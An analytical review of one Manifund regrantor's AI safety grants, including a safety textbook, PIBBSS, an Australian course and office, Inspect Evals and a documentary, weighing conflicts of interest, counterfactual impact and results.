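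Kidd's role as an adviser to Catalyze was both a conflict of interest and part of his case for the grant. He worried that the team had little experience of selecting people, and one of his answers was that he and another adviser would supply it. This may well be true, but he was partly vouching for himself, so a donor relying on his judgement would want someone else to check it.

Richardson argued that grants to projects a regrantor is involved in deserve extra scepticism, because donors who value that work can fund it directly. Catalyze is a milder case, since Kidd advised it but did not run it. His connection to Luthien is less direct, but its founder went through both MATS and the incubator he advised, and Luthien's Manifund page has no statement from him about either connection.

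Kidd's inside knowledge was most useful for the Catalyze grant. He had seen first-hand that scholars wanted to start organisations and didn't know how, he had watched Kozaronek work, and few others were offering money. His knowledge was less useful for Luthien, where a fund had already put in seven times as much. This is a general problem with funding one's own alumni, because the people a regrantor knows best often already have a good reputation that other funders can see. Someone equally able who never got into MATS may need the money more and have no way to get Kidd's attention.

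Even with Luthien and Coordinal included, known grants to teams with MATS alumni total only $80,000, about 16% of the money he has granted. Half of the $80,000 came from his first budget, and such teams are known to have received about 9% of what he has granted since.

Mikolaj Kniejski's *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs* asked in late 2024 for between $500 and $3,000 to compare safety organisations by measures such as papers, citations, people trained and money received. Kidd offered to pay part of the cost of this outside check, saying he knew of very little public analysis of this kind. Kniejski had found only four existing estimates, one of them MATS's assessment of itself.

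Kidd listed more conflicts of interest this time, including MATS, the London office, his advisory roles and his position as a regrantor, which he is probably more likely to keep if the projects he funds succeed. He left part of the funding to other donors so that he would not be the only funder, and he asked Kniejski to publish the data and name him as a possible source of bias.

Kniejski turned down the grant and then dropped the project, having concluded from the literature that nobody really knew what to do in technical safety research. Manifund lists the project as unfunded, with $0 raised.

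Chen had doubted from the start that Kniejski was the right person. He thought the work required technical expertise, grantmaking experience or inside knowledge of the field, and people who have these usually have ties to the organisations under review. He was also unsure that cost-effectiveness was a good measure for research, where results are much harder to count than in global health. In September 2025, Claire Zabel, a grantmaker, wrote in the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that AI changes too quickly for estimates to stay useful for long.

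Others have started to work on this problem. *GiveWell for AI Safety* drew on about 20 hours of work in 2025, and Chen and Marcus Abramovitch later estimated the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety. In April 2026 Chen said that Manifund was not preparing any more analyses.

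## Grants for courses, research programmes and public communication

In spring 2024, soon after his budget had grown fivefold, Kidd commented on a proposal from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit. He wrote that he thought CAIS was great and expected to fund it, but would first look for projects where his grants "funge less" with those of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and similar funders. Grants funge when one replaces another. If Kidd pays for something a foundation would have paid for anyway, the foundation saves money and the project gains nothing. No later grant in his ledger has CAIS in its title.

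Kidd liked one proposal, a tool for telling whether people or machines had made a piece of media, so much that he asked why it needed Manifund at all. He listed eight investors who ought to be interested. But he saw a reason to give to Epoch AI, the forecasting group, even though it already had funding. When someone worried about its reliance on OpenAI, he answered that giving through Manifund would reduce that reliance.

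Kidd also used the test to divide a single project, the 2024 conference on AI, animals and digital minds. He expected animal welfare donors to find most of it easy to fund, which was partly why he gave only $1,500, for the quarter about digital minds. For the 2025 conference he used the same fraction and gave $7,500, which implies a total cost of about $30,000.

The method limits the size of Kidd's grants but gives him little control over what they fund. The organisers had already run the 2024 event without guaranteed funding, so his $1,500 covered part of its cost, as any other donor's money would have, and could not add a session on digital minds.

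### The AI safety textbook

Kidd's largest grant, $39,000 in about May 2024, funded an AI safety textbook. Most AI safety courses assigned lists of blog posts and papers, which Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Markov Grey and Jeanne Salle wanted to replace with one continuous text. They explained in their proposal that each reading tended to assume knowledge from several others, and that writers used different words for the same idea. Grey had seen about half the participants in such courses drop out by the fourth week. The team had worked for seven or eight months without funding and thought it needed six more to finish.

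Kidd expected the field to grow 10- to 100-fold over the next 10 to 20 years, with university groups driving much of the growth, and he thought these groups needed ready-made teaching materials. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also written a textbook, but Kidd saw it as an introduction, while Segerie's would cover current technical research in depth. Kidd also liked that Segerie had tried out early chapters on students and that the online version would be free.

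Kidd doubted that a book could stay current without permanent funding and a permanent home, and wondered whether it should eventually become a wiki. He didn't know Grey very well, nor the proposed editor, Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University. He advised the team to find editors who knew AI strategy and governance.

The $39,000 was the project's minimum funding. Grey could not start full-time until six months' pay was certain, and Kidd thought Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were unlikely to provide it. Kidd's budget was also five times the previous year's, so he compared the $39,000 to a $7,800 grant from the old budget and judged that the textbook would have merited that amount.

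Lowering the bar is reasonable when there is more money to spend, because the best opportunities get funded first. But by this argument, a project that was just good enough for $7,800 in 2023 would be good enough for $39,000 in 2024, at a fifth of the impact per dollar. That makes sense only if good projects had become that much scarcer relative to Kidd's budget.

The book became the *AI Safety Atlas*, a nine-chapter website. The project is based at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which Segerie co-founded and directs. Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, became a contributing author, partly filling the gap in governance expertise that Kidd had pointed out.

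Kidd was wrong about Open Philanthropy. In a second appeal on Manifund in early 2025, *AI Safety Atlas*, the team wrote that the foundation and Kidd's regrant had together paid for the first six months. Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) name only Open Philanthropy as the funder in *AI Safety Atlas*. If the foundation would have paid without him, Kidd's grant mostly let the project start earlier. He was right that the project would need lasting support. By the second appeal, it had one full-time worker and was seeking at least €47,000 to continue for six months. Kidd called the Atlas "awesome" and encouraged others to donate, but his ledger shows no second grant.

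The authors reported more than 400 students within six months and described the adoption as largely organic. The courses in the appeal add up to about 470 students a year, but 350 of them were in the ML4Good bootcamps and at two French universities. Segerie founded ML4Good, according to *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026), and had taught the university course three times before the grant. The bootcamps and the university course had also used earlier drafts of the text. Courses that the authors did not start are better evidence of demand, though they had fewer students. The organisers of one such course, at the University of British Columbia, used the text and chose it again.

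Since then the outside use has grown. CeSIA's *Impact* reports that AI Safety Collab, a European course, went from about 80 students to more than 300 in the second quarter of 2025, and gives a total of over 1,000 students. CeSIA also projects 7,300 independent readers a year from its web traffic. These figures don't show how many readers went on to do safety work, which was Kidd's reason for wanting the book. Still, a free textbook that several independent courses keep using is a good result for $39,000, even if the credit is shared with another funder.

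### Speculative research at PIBBSS

Around September 2024, Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence or PrincInt, which brings researchers from fields such as biology, economics and philosophy into AI safety. Kidd described its work as mostly basic research that is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if making AI safe turns out to be harder than he expects, for example because researchers cannot rely on AI systems to help.

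Kidd estimated that about half of the technical research at MATS was basic and half applied, and he thought this was the better mix overall. But because MATS and the AI companies already did so much applied work, he saw room for an organisation that concentrated on basic research. He also valued the organisation as a place to develop what MATS calls "Connectors", people who link theory with experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. He cited Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics, to study neural networks, and Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI companies liable for harm under tort law.

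Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS would drift towards mainstream interpretability because that was easier to fund. He wanted it to "embrace the weird" while keeping high academic standards. He had not examined how it chose applicants, and he admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate speculative research. He deferred to experts, and thought PIBBSS was well placed to supply that expertise. This was awkward because PIBBSS was also applying for the grant, and that probably explains why he urged it to publish its selection process and ask for criticism.

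Kidd called the grant "not very counterfactual" because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a track record, so he gave only the minimum, $25,000. This was still his second-largest grant, although he considered the project less in need of his money than smaller ones. He could have offered $10,000 and left it pending until other donors made up the difference, but he preferred to secure the project's place on the site so that others had time to consider it. He said he might give much more later, but he hasn't so far. Gavin Leech, another regrantor, gave the project $25,000 in December 2025.

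One commenter on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the version of Kidd's comment on the forum LessWrong, did not accept the contrast between speculative and mainstream work. The commenter defended speculative research more strongly than Kidd had, but argued that it benefits hugely from close contact with experiments. On this view, a move towards studying real networks could improve the unusual ideas, and the important question is whether PIBBSS still takes on questions that other programmes would reject.

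PrincInt has continued to recruit from a broad range of fields. Its summer 2026 fellowship in London sought people from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory, paired them with safety mentors, and paid them $4,000 a month plus housing support. PIBBSS then advertised its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, to a similar range of disciplines. This is only partial evidence against drift, because a biologist can spend a fellowship on ordinary interpretability.

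Kidd argued that Connectors need 12 to 24 months to develop, longer than MATS gives them, but a PIBBSS fellowship lasts only about three months. If PIBBSS produces more Connectors than MATS, the reason is more likely to be whom it selects and the freedom it gives them than the length of its fellowship.

### A course and an office in Australia

Kidd had been going to AI safety conferences in Australia for five years, so he had knowledge that few other funders shared. About 12 Australians had been MATS scholars, roughly 4% of its alumni at the time, and he thought they had done very well. Australians can also get British and American work visas fairly easily.

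Around December 2024 he gave $14,901 to start the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA). It adapted ARENA, a month-long research engineering course in the UK, into weekend sessions for people who could not leave their jobs. Kidd had met several students and software engineers at conferences who seemed to want such a programme. He was mainly concerned that the organiser had not yet found a qualified teaching assistant, though he expected that to be easier once the programme had funding. He also noted the usual risk that graduates would use their training to advance AI capabilities.

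Kidd paid for the whole course because he thought it was cheap, at $459 to $596 a participant. The higher figure includes $3,419 for room bookings, which he trusted the organiser to return if it wasn't needed. The lower figure covers only the remaining $11,482. Both figures imply 25 participants.

About two months later he gave $5,167 to AI Safety ANZ, the group behind TARA, for two months of office space in Sydney. He was an unpaid adviser to the group. He argued that shared offices had helped produce important organisations elsewhere, including METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which started in the MATS office in London. He added that Australia might help broker AI treaties between the US and China, and that people at the office could support a national AI safety institute.

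These are ambitious hopes for an office costing about $30,000 a year, and Kidd acknowledged several weaknesses. The neighbouring University of Sydney ranked 69th in the world for computer science, and he knew of no research group there dedicated to AI safety. He also thought there might not be enough strong people or new organisations to fill the space. He funded the full request because it was small and urgent, but warned that the group would soon need a larger donor.

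One of Kidd's doubts now looks less serious, because by April 2026 Sydney had Lyptus Research, an early-stage safety group to which Joel Becker gave $150,000 that month. This suggests that Kidd was right to expect new organisations in the city, though it doesn't show that the office helped to create Lyptus. The two grants complement each other, since people who finish a weekend course need somewhere to go next.

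### Keeping Inspect Evals running

Inspect Evals is a free collection of tests for AI systems, with more than 90 in September 2025. Researchers often publish tests with code that is hard to run and nobody maintains. The project's engineers rewrite these tests to a common standard, fix bugs and review contributions from outside programmers. Users include the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR.

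The British institute was also the main funder. The maintainers had asked it to pay for the equivalent of three full-time workers, but after budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax, its contract for September to November 2025 covered only 1.2. In Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, the team asked for $50,000 to cover the shortfall while it looked for other funders. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most requests promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45. Users had also complained of more serious problems, including tests that failed unnoticed.

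Three regrantors covered the request in October 2025. Kidd gave $19,997, Neel Nanda gave $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000. Nanda wrote that his grant filled the remaining gap, so Kidd must have given before him. By the team's figures, Kidd's grant would pay for about 0.7 of a full-time worker for three months.

As of spring 2026, the project's page had comments from Nanda, Hobbhahn and Austin Chen but none from Kidd, which is odd because the grant was one of his six largest. Hobbhahn had seen the team improve several tests considerably. Nanda said testing wasn't his field, but he thought good open-source tools were often neglected and was reassured by the list of users. Both believed a larger funder should take over.

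The grant is easier to defend because it covers a short gap in funding rather than providing a permanent subsidy. A government institute that depends on a tool can reasonably be expected to pay for it, and private donors who step in may make it easier for the institute to pay less. But the team warned that without the money it would have to cut either its managers or its engineers, and that cutting engineers would stop most reviews and bug fixes.

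The project's new technical lead, Jay Bailey, had been a MATS scholar, so counting employees as well as founders raises the total for grants to teams with known MATS alumni from $80,000 to about $100,000. Three of the project's engineers lived in Sydney or Melbourne, which fits Kidd's view of Australian talent.

### Small grants, early and late

Several of Kidd's smaller grants added to much larger sums from others. In June 2025 he made two payments of $5,000 to Apart Research, which runs short research events and helps participants publish. Apart had appealed for urgent support because its funding was about to end, and it raised $135,000 on Manifund, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, another regrantor. Kidd had already given Apart $5,000 from his first budget.

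Kidd gave $5,000 to the AI 2027 team in May 2025, the month after it published its widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Nanda and Chen each gave $5,000 at the same time. The team was already well known, so the three were not discovering new talent, but their combined $15,000 could still pay for some extra research.

Another $5,000 from his first budget went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The ledger lists the purpose as "AI Policy work" but doesn't show what share of that work the grant covered.

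The 2024 shallow review of AI safety reflects better on regranting than on Kidd, who gave only $1,000 of the $9,000 that he and Nanda granted to Leech. Nanda's $8,000 alone was enough to pay for the basic version, the minimum Leech had asked for. Richardson endorsed the grant afterwards, but noted that the review got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the 2023 edition and that Nanda was less sure it had been a particularly good use of money. The polished report for policymakers, part of the $17,000 version, never appeared because Open Philanthropy chose not to fund it. The leftover money went towards the 2025 edition.

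Kidd funded *Making God*, a documentary about AI risk for a general audience, at a much earlier stage. He gave $5,000 in April 2025, when the production was two people with a camera, and Marcus Abramovitch added $5,000 the next month. By March 2026 the film-makers had raised or secured about $1.6 million, according to Manifund's *Making God Update* (2026). They had also partnered with Insight Films, a British company whose documentaries have appeared on Netflix, and interviewed Geoffrey Hinton and Stephen Fry.

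The film-makers thanked their Manifund donors for getting them "off the ground". Kidd's share is only 0.3% of the later total, but an unknown team may need a few thousand dollars to film something it can show investors. His grant is therefore more likely to have made a difference than the $5,000 for the AI 2027 team, though it was also riskier. In March 2026 the film-makers were still filming, hoped to reach the Sundance festival in 2027 and had no agreed sale to a streaming service, so the money raised shows interest from backers but not yet from the public.

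### A deleted project

One of Kidd's larger grants is now hard to examine. In April 2025 his ledger listed $20,000, paid around August 2024, for "AI Policy Breakthroughs — Empowering Insiders". The current ledger still includes the payment, but the title has been replaced with "Project deleted", with no explanation. The comments on his profile in April 2025 did not include his reasons for the grant. A $10,000 payment from the summer of 2026 has no title. Together the two payments make up about 6% of the money he has granted.
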